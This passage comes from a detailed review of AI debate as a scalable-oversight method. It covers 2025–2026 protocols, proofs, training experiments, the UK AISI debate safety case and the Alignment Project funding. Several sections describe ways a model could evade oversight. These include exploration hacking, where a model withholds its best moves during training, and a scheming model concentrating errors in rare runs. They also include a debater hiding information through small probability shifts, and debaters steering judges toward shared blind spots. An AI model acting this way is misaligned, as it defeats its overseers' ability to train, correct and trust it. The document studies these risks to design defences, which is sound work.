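4. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
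5. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round. In the last round a person judges the claim, and that judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. In the original game, Bob had to pick one sub-claim to attack and would have been wrong nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, he can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so his estimates still imply that Alice's claim is false.

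Alice has to choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap. Either way she averages zero, so a flaw she can't find doesn't help her.

The proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could profit from his estimates on average, the proof adjusts them to remove that profit. This process ends after a limited number of adjustments, so there is always a Bob who can keep her from profiting on average without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

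The proof doesn't give developers a way to build this Bob, because each adjustment requires the true answers to the sub-claims. The upper limit on his size also grows about eightfold with every extra sub-claim, so Alice can use only a few at a time. Bob must also be able to do whatever Alice can do. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post about the work (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

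### What an honest prover needs

Letting Bob be unsure also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim, so Alice has very little error to expose.

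The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the main claim's probability by at most ρ times ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. In the example, errors of 0.01 change the main claim's probability by 1, so ρ is 100.

To make lying unprofitable for Bob, each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before, so his penalty grows the longer he puts off getting caught. Suppose that ρ is 4 and that Bob gives a true claim an 80% chance, then gives its sub-claims probabilities that imply only 50%. Alice correctly said that 80% was too low, but she loses 0.3 because the sub-claims imply a lower figure. Bob's estimates are now wrong about the main claim by 0.5, so he must be wrong about at least one sub-claim by 0.125 or more. Alice picks that one. If the next round is the last and the person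 agrees with her, she gains at least four times 0.125, or 0.5, which is more than she lost.

The original preprint was stricter, requiring errors to shrink by at least half from the sub-claims to the main claim. A reader of the forum post pointed out that this rules out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The preprint also contained a mistake. The corrected version of July 2026, which has three more authors, lets errors grow but requires more computation for training when they do.

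Training needs extra debates because the reward for honesty is weak. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of the last round's value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, here 4⁵ = 1,024. This is still far fewer than the roughly 100,000 needed in the original game if Bob had to guess among ten sub-claims in each round.

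An honest Alice may be unable to win with an unstable argument, which makes the protocol less useful, but it is no less safe because a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. The exception is when developers make an argument stable by requiring many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. It would count five newspaper articles based on the same press release as five independent pieces of evidence.

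Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she commented under the forum post that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty had always been to reject them without also rejecting good arguments, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. The theorem doesn't resolve her objection, because it doesn't establish how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge this gap. They and Piliouras hope that claims based on plenty of noisy evidence will usually have stable arguments, and that developers can use a program such as Lean to check mathematical proofs, which usually aren't stable.

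### Right on average

The 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In the example with ten sub-claims, Alice will sometimes pick the false one by luck, say that Bob's 90% is too high, and win a large reward for a dishonest argument. The score of a single debate therefore doesn't reliably show who was right. An average guarantee may be good enough for training, where a model learns from thousands of scores, but not for someone who needs an answer to one question.

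The guarantee also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is weaker than the Nash equilibrium the originators hoped for. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's estimates to suit one particular Alice. If she changes how she argues, he may need new estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which adds to the computation needed for training.

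### Spot checks on a majority

A protocol published in October 2026 removes both of these weaknesses. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin designed it with Brown-Cohen and Lijie Chen of Berkeley. Irving was not an author. Bob no longer gives probabilities. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true, and Bob either objects that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round.

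Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system writing a social science paper. It claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the true share is at most a half, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so checking one of the papers she cites at random will catch a lie at least one time in four, even if Bob has no idea which ones she misreported.

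Suppose instead that she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single misreported paper would overturn the majority, and a random check among the 50 might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the rules, Bob can point this out, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are genuine. Li and colleagues defend the rule by saying that nobody should trust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. This seems reasonable for a literature review, but some true claims do depend on a narrow majority, and Alice can't win with one unless she finds another way to argue for it.

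The measure of how heavily a conclusion depends on individual sub-claims is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. For every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

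ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

Bob draws sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she misreported form one of these sets, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a misreported sub-claim.

| Alice's argument | Misreports needed to support a false claim | Weight of each sub-claim she relies on | ρ | Bob's chance of drawing a misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
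| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 1/17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| Two steps, both necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | At least 50% |

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the first claim also depends on one key document being genuine. The document gets a weight of 1 and each paper still gets 1/17, for a total of 4.9. Bob then checks the document about 20% of the time, compared with 1.5% if he drew from all 67 items with equal odds.

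This sensitivity is the same quantity as stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols work for the same problems, but the newer one is simpler to run.

### The price of a deeper argument

A sub-claim may itself need an argument. After d rounds, the chance that Bob has traced a lie to the bottom of the argument is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. If the developers repeat the debate 300 times, they will catch a false answer about 99% of the time, while an honest Alice never loses. If every claim rests on 99 others, the full argument has about 970,000 claims at the bottom, far more than the 300 judgements humans would have to make. Doubly efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole argument.

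Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as an oracle that can only answer questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, an honest Bob and the judge together must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions. If they ask fewer, there is always some set of answers they would probably never check that would overturn the conclusion, so a true claim and a false one could look the same to them. In the example, they would need at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time.

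This helps explain the obfuscated arguments of 2020. In the ten-level example, every claim rests on two necessary steps, so ρ is 2 and the new protocol catches the lie no more often than blind guessing. The lower bound shows that no other protocol could do much better, as long as the bottom steps are separate questions that only a human can answer.

Shamir's single-prover method avoids this limit because it uses an exact description of the calculation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could describe human judgement exactly, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge about it would help.

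In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, if developers repeat the debate often enough. Bob can follow the same procedure against every Alice, so developers don't have to keep retraining him as she changes. Alice still has to know the answers to her sub-claims, and everyone has to agree in advance on how the sub-claims combine.

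But Bob now does little debating. He calculates weights and draws a sub-claim at random, which an ordinary program could do once the rule for combining sub-claims is explicit. In the 2018 proposal, the opponent was supposed to use its intelligence to lead the judge to the flaw. The October protocol is closer to the spot checks that Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed as a way to avoid debate. Li and colleagues describe that team's robustness condition as a special case of their own, and ask whether a future protocol could get past the limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

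### How much a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, measures how much the judge of a debate must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits, counting both the question and the debate, that a judge must read to always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit to the disputed step's index.

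A judge can't read much less than this. After each bit, the judge decides where to look next, so a judge who reads three bits can reach at most seven different places (one for the first bit, two for the second and four for the third). If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million places, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Choosing where to look at random could reduce this by only about three bits.

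The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That figure is close to the minimum, and harder problems can take more. If the number of steps in the judge's calculation is the cube of the question's length, the judge needs to read only about 63 bits.

It is also possible that no ordinary problem needs much more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs at least six bits more than the logarithm of its input length would imply that any circuit for that problem needs at least eight logic gates per bit of input. The best such result for a specific problem is about five gates per bit, so proving that debate is inefficient in this sense would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

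The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not reduce the computation they need or address obfuscated arguments. Reading a single bit is also much easier than deciding whether a scientific study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among the open problems.

### Hidden messages in true reports

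Even a protocol that always gives the right verdict leaves Alice some choice over how she argues. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ask how she could use that choice. In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She could choose evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance, a question nobody asked her to settle.

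Holland and colleagues analyse this in the version of doubly efficient debate where human judgements vary. Because the judge tolerates small errors, Alice can shift all her probabilities slightly up if a hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. They prove that a small enough shift hardly affects her chance of winning, while the information it reveals grows with the square of the shift and with the number of steps.

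Their formulas suggest the effect would be slow. In the most stable case they consider, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Revealing most of a yes-or-no secret would then take on the order of six million steps, depending on a constant the theorem doesn't specify. This could matter over a very long computation, but not in debates of a few hundred words.

Holland and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that lets Bob challenge the average error over many recent steps. Averaging reveals a constant bias because honest errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 256 steps, Bob could detect a shift of 1/2,400, but the judge would have to do more checking. A debater that changed the direction of its bias according to a code could still avoid detection.

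The mathematics covers less than the bridge example suggests. It measures how much information the debate contains about the hidden fact, not whether a person reading it would notice or be misled. It also doesn't cover prover-estimator debate, where Alice has more freedom because she writes her own sub-claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already listed hiding information in sub-claims as an open problem. The objection doesn't affect the proofs that verdicts are correct. It matters most when people also read the debates to make other decisions, and less when developers use only the verdict as a reward.

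### Whether models can learn the game

These theorems all show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models on the full prover-estimator game. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions from QuALITY, the collection of long texts used at New York University. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claims in place of people.

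The estimator trained in every iteration to make its probabilities match those judgements, and the prover trained in every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning. Neither improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely between iterations. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the larger provers' rewards stayed near zero.

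Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the models settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their results look more like a failure to learn anything. A measure of how far the smallest prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. A prover needs to be able to split up a claim sensibly to carry out an obfuscated argument.

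Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. They attribute the failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and call them structural, not a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable judgements among the likely causes, and they didn't test the models on obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that small models fail with this training method, but not whether stronger ones would. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on well-formed sub-claims before letting the two models compete.

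In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add learning to the theory of debate. They note that earlier theorems mostly assume debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas debaters in training have to work this out from verdicts, without being told the true answers. They also see learning as important because they expect an AI system's main advantage over people to be that it has learned more about the world, rather than that it has more computing power.

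In the simplest example, there is one question with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument proves the right answer whatever the opponent says. The other is empty, and the judge believes the opponent when the proposer uses it. The proposer doesn't know which answer is right or which argument works, so one time in four it starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument. If the opponent attacks, the proposer loses and tries something else, making at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the opponent agrees with everything, the proposer keeps winning with the wrong answer and never learns the right one.

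An opponent that only minimizes its worst-case losses has no incentive to attack, because in the worst case it loses every debate anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring regret, which counts only the debates the opponent could have won. This is a useful correction to the formal definition, but it matters less for experiments like DeepMind's, where the reward for each win already gives the critic an incentive to attack.

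The paper also constructs a case where opposing debaters can be wrong on half of the questions, even with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. It suggests that developers explore cooperative training. The example shows that competition can slow learning. It doesn't show that cooperation would be safe, because its cooperating debaters both want to find the right answer, which developers can't take for granted.

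Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying for debate as a training method. In one example, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But if the judge gives an average of 1,000 wrong verdicts, any pair of debaters makes at least 1,500 mistakes on average. More generally, for some tasks that learners need d mistakes to master with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels need add only about k mistakes, plus an amount that grows more slowly.

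Lechner and colleagues prove that such tasks exist, but not that they are typical. DeepMind's proposer, for instance, improved despite its judge's mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out how sensitive debate training is to a judge's mistakes on realistic tasks, and the theory gives developers a reason to run them before relying on a judge who is only mostly right.

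## Debate at the UK AI Security Institute and after Irving's departure, 2024–2026

Irving left DeepMind in late 2023 and in April 2024 joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, where he became chief scientist. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He spent much of his time there working out what a developer would need, beyond a theorem about the debate game, to rely on debate.

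Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved mainly because safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself and because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies, where safety research can speed up AI development in general. At the time, most of the institute's technical work was testing models for dangerous abilities. When Irving asked what he would do if other people already had that covered, someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases.

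A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants have long had to write them. The institute's alignment team, led by the former Treasury official Benjamin Hilton, used safety cases to plan its research, which began with debate. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described how the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time.

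### A researcher in a sealed data centre

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Hilton and Irving published their safety case sketch for debate in 2025. They imagine an AI company that uses a model to help with its own research. One copy of the model answers the developers' questions but can't run any code. A second copy works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

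The argument that this second copy is safe has four steps:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Its error rate stays low once it is in use.
4. Errors this rare can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The main threat to the first step is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best moves during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might know a strong objection but never raise it because it would prefer people not to learn about it. The critic then never earns a reward for raising the objection, and the developers may conclude that the proposer's answer has no flaw. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They suggest freezing one debater, training the other against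 it for longer and seeing whether the frozen one's reward falls. They also suggest drawing many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much better the debaters could have done. They didn't know how to obtain a reliable guarantee by any of these methods.

DeepMind's later training runs are only slightly reassuring. Training overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, but an exploration hacker would try to protect its behaviour from training, and this model did not.

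The second step depends on the full tree of possible arguments. The tree has too many branches for people to judge them all, so debate has to reach the same verdict with less human judging. That requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues were relying on prover-estimator debate, which they had not yet published, to provide one. The verdict on the full tree also has to be true, and it might not be even if the debaters play perfectly. For example, a word could change its meaning between sub-claims, as "the iceberg" did in OpenAI's physics debates. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this, and people who judge only the last sub-claims may not notice the change.

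The third step relies on online training, which continues while the model is in use. Each answer or action is debated, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results, so it remains under the same pressure to be truthful. But some errors will take effect before retraining corrects them, so the method suits only work in which a single error does little damage.

For the fourth step, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and ruining a research project takes 20 bad actions. An average run contains two bad actions. If errors occur independently, a run with 20 is practically impossible.

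A scheming model with the same average error rate of 0.1%, though, could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take 20 bad actions in the tenth. Its copies wouldn't have to communicate to do this, because each could decide at random whether to misbehave. Developers therefore need to limit the errors within each run as well as the average.

Buhl and colleagues add a final check that could help. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate has a one-in-four chance of catching a false paper, 20 independent debates would let only 0.3% of false papers through. But a paper with a flaw that people consistently fail to recognise could pass all 20.

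### Two empty boxes

The sketch is a diagram with boxes for the evidence behind each claim. Buhl and colleagues left the box empty for two claims. One was their hunch that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong strategies. The other was the stability condition of prover-estimator debate, which is that small errors in the debate wouldn't change its result.

| What has to be true | Support in 2025 | What was missing |
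|---|---|---|
| Debaters with limited computing power can play well | A proof, for prover-estimator debate | Evidence that ordinary training finds these strategies |
| Training explores enough | Early ideas | A method that works |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | The same protocol | Evidence that real arguments are stable enough |
| People judge well enough | A plan for trial debates | A way to find unknown biases, and a standard for how much error is acceptable |
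| Behaviour stays the same in use | Online training | A method for work where one error is too many |
| The setting limits the damage | The sealed data centre and regular resets | An answer to gradual sabotage, and to a model that becomes more capable in use |

Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 has since filled some of the gaps, but it also needs stable arguments, and the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate failed.

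The sketch also covers only systems that aren't extremely superhuman. Its authors expect the most dangerous systems will have to work in settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. They hope an earlier system, used under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. For riskier uses, they suggest having the model generate many candidate actions, which would be debated before it carries one out. This would catch some errors in time, but the developers would still need a separate argument that the model isn't pretending to be aligned.

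### Blind spots that judges share

Random mistakes by judges should largely cancel out over a long training run, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. Hilton and Irving proposed a partial defence against this in 2025. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may declare up to a fixed share of questions unreliable and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. Suppose the share is 1% and Alice is arguing that a drug is safe. Her case rests on 20 judgements about statistical tests. Because questions about such tests make up only 0.8% of the total, Bob can reverse all 20. Alice then wins only if she has a second line of evidence, such as what happened to patients who took the drug for years. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, she can win exactly when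 her argument would survive any set of errors within the permitted share.

The rule can also defeat honest arguments. A reader gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so Bob could reject all of them. Alice would lose unless she could prove the answer without human judgement. Many specialised questions might have the same problem.

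The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to very strange ones, most of which people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they can't assume that people are as reliable on those as on ordinary questions.

Hilton and Irving propose a new use of cross-examination to stop Bob from changing his mind about what is unreliable. They would save a copy of him, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. The judge would consult Cliff about each question as it comes up, resetting him every time, and developers would test him on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would need to have worked out his objections before the debate reaches them, which could be very hard.

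Another reader asked how anyone could set the permitted share without an answer key. One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger teams of experts who have more time. Another was to keep raising the share until debate stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. The second method would find the most protection developers can get while debate remains useful, which may be less than they need.

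The cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris has argued that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members don't share them. If five jurors all get the same 30% of questions wrong, their majority vote is wrong on those questions too. A debater who knows which questions those are can raise the jury's error rate further by steering the debate towards them. Voting improved accuracy in the 2026 jury experiment by Carro and colleagues, but its debaters had no training in finding shared weaknesses.

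UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes human biases as highly correlated, both between judges and over time. It also includes the problem of how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent, because prover-estimator debate sometimes has to assume that they are.

### The Alignment Project

The institute wanted outside researchers to work on such problems too. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Amazon Web Services also offered £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million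 on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that the fund had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. By then, new backers had brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI, where debate began, gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic had backed the fund from the start. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four of the projects were Canadian. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the latest official figures as over £27 million for over 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

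Debate featured prominently in the fund's list of research questions. UK AISI said this reflected what its researchers and their collaborators had worked on so far, and didn't mean that debate was more important than other areas. The list includes ten problems about debate protocols, and UK AISI writes in it that every existing protocol is insufficient in some way.

One problem is how to bring back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without losing prover-estimator debate's protection against obfuscated arguments. Another is how to design a game in which debaters have no reason to hold back their best answers. Such a game might, for instance, let players propose an extension to a correct but incomplete answer.

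The institute also asks whether theorists could aim for honesty instead of correctness. Current theorems give no guarantee when a question has no answer that debate can reliably establish. A weaker guarantee might ensure that the model gives its real best guess, and might work for less stable arguments. It would require a definition of honesty that a proof can use, which the team that proposed debate had already found difficult in 2018.

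The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped develop the theory of delegating a computation to an untrusted server, and Buck Shlegeris, who worked on iterated amplification with Christiano and Amodei. In her statement for UK AISI, Goldwasser calls approaches that seek provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental", because AI is an attractive target for attack.

None of the three projects described in the February announcement is about debate itself. The closest is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals, whereas a critic in debate is trained to win. The other two projects apply the economics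 of incentives to AI systems and try to make the results of training more predictable. The announcement gives no figure for debate, so the £27 million doesn't measure the fund's spending on it.

### One bet among several

Irving left the institute in 2026. In a 29 June interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Tom Reed, a former colleague from the institute, that he had moved because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. By then he had co-founded a nonprofit called Sequent Research, which became Resolution two weeks after its launch. Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend had started a company called Sequent about a month before his own announcement.

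The new organisation brought together members of the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Pfau was among the founders, so two of the four people who wrote the safety case sketch had now left government. More of their colleagues were due to follow. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and wants AI systems to do much of the research.

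Scalable oversight, which includes debate and amplification, is one of five areas in Resolution's launch announcement. It is closely connected to another, learning theory, because, as the founders point out, a safe equilibrium in debate doesn't help if practical training can't reach it. The other areas are game theory, methods for reasoning about what a model knows, and personas, meaning groups of traits that tend to occur together in a model. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise dictators. Understanding these links might help developers preserve good traits as models become more capable.

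When 80,000 Hours asked which technique was most likely to work, Irving named a combination of personas, scalable oversight and a better understanding of how models learn. He said he still saw no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a problem he had fully understood only a couple of years earlier. He also said that today's models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours. This might partly explain why extra rounds have added so little in most experiments. If so, those experiments are weak evidence about long debates between much stronger models.

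Irving still sees value in setting capable opponents against each other. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could decide when to call a vote, and would do so when enough of his opponents were out of the room. Irving argued that an equally skilful rival could have pointed this out, and the senators would have changed the rule. The example depends on the same assumption as the 2018 proposal, that the judge can understand a trick once somebody explains it. Senators could easily understand Johnson's trick, but a human judge might not understand one devised by a much more capable AI system.

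Irving's wish for theory comes partly from a disagreement with Amodei, another of debate's originators. At OpenAI in about 2018, they discussed whether a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more powerful. Amodei thought it would, and Irving was less sure. At DeepMind, Irving later worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After some training on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should depend on it. He regards mathematical models as one way to study superhuman systems before anyone builds them.

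Resolution has far more money for this than the Alignment Project had. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder so far. The grant has to support all of Resolution's areas of work, which are still changing. For example, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Its author thinks that such research probably won't help much if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it is a higher priority.

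UK AISI's alignment team had broadened its published research before Irving left. Prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, and the papers UK AISI lists for the second half of that year include one on prompts that bring out an unwanted trait during training so that it is weaker afterwards, and one on whether models that grade themselves learn to tamper with their own reward. The team continues to advise Alignment Project grant holders. The government had planned a second round of funding for summer 2026, but UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely that year. It expects to offer other academic grants.

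## How independent the uptake has been

Irving left DeepMind in late 2023 and the UK institute in the first half of 2026, and others kept publishing about debate each time. But some of them were his former colleagues, so their work could still owe a lot to him. The closest link between each main work's authors and any of the three originators gives a better idea of how independent the work is.

### Twenty-eight works and their ties

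In the table below, "colleague or employer" means that at least one author had written with an originator or worked for Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded. The links come from author lists, affiliations and any acknowledgements that name somebody relevant. "None found" doesn't rule out a conversation at a conference or comments on a draft.

| Closest tie | Year | Work | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator as author | 2018 | The original proposal | Irving, Christiano, Amodei |
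| Originator as author | 2019 | *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | Irving |
| Originator as author | 2020 | OpenAI's physics debates | Christiano, Irving |
| Originator as author | 2020 | The obfuscated arguments update | Christiano |
| Originator as author | 2023 | Doubly efficient debate | Irving |
| Originator as author | 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | Irving |
| Originator as author | 2025 | The safety case sketch from UK AISI | Irving |
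| Originator as author | 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how much a judge must read | Irving |
| Colleague or employer | 2022 | Parrish's two trials at NYU | Bowman, who began his leave at Anthropic that year |
| Colleague or employer | 2023 | NYU's main trial with human debaters | Bowman |
| Colleague or employer | 2023 | Radhakrishnan's training runs | Anthropic |
| Colleague or employer | 2024 | Khan's experiments with persuasive models | Bowman and others at Anthropic |
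| Colleague or employer | 2024 | Google DeepMind's test of weak judges | Brown-Cohen |
| Colleague or employer | 2026 | Kenton and colleagues on debate training | Brown-Cohen |
| Colleague or employer | 2026 | Li and colleagues | Brown-Cohen |
| Mentoring | 2026 | Arcadia Alignment | Probably Simon Marshall |
| None found | 2019 | Kovařík and Carey | |
| None found | 2024 | Arnesen's self-play training at NYU | Indirect, through Bowman's group |
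| None found | 2025 | Rahman's trial on disputed claims | Indirect: Shi Feng, an author, had written with Bowman |
| None found | 2025 | Engels and colleagues | |
| None found | 2025 | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | |
| None found | 2026 | Chen, Kalai and Xi | |
| None found | 2026 | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Indirect, through code and advice from NYU |
| None found | 2026 | The MATS team's training runs | One mentor works at Arcadia Alignment |
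| None found | 2026 | Guan and Hou | |
| None found | 2026 | Holland and colleagues | |
| None found | 2026 | Carro and colleagues | They cite a research agenda by Irving |

Eleven of the 13 works up to the end of 2024 have a tie to an originator, compared with six of the 15 since then. Some placements are debatable. The first of Parrish's trials came out in April 2022, possibly before Bowman started at Anthropic, and Arnesen's paper could arguably move up a category because its authors came from Bowman's group. Someone else might also choose a different 28 works. But most of the unconnected work is clearly recent.

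In the first group, Irving is the only originator with listed work after 2020. Christiano's last listed work is from 2020, and Amodei's only one is the original proposal.

### What other groups added

Later groups now borrow from one another as well as from the 2018 paper, which is good evidence that work on debate no longer depends on the original team. Carro and colleagues trace their consultancy condition to the 2023 NYU trial and list Khan's, DeepMind's and Rahman's teams among its later users. OpenAI had planned a similar comparison in 2019, but others copied NYU's version. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal built their software on Arnesen's. A new group in 2026 could take the questions, the baseline and the code from NYU, and only the basic game from the original team.

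Google DeepMind's experiments are the most expensive sign of independent interest. Both papers came out after Irving had left, the second more than two and a half years after. Each has 11 authors, and four people (Kenton, Siegel, Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah) worked on both. The company also has a standing team for what it calls amplified oversight, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field. A company is unlikely to train Gemini models on a former employee's idea unless the people still there believe in it. But they learned of it at a company where Irving had led a team on the subject, and Shah had been his colleague.

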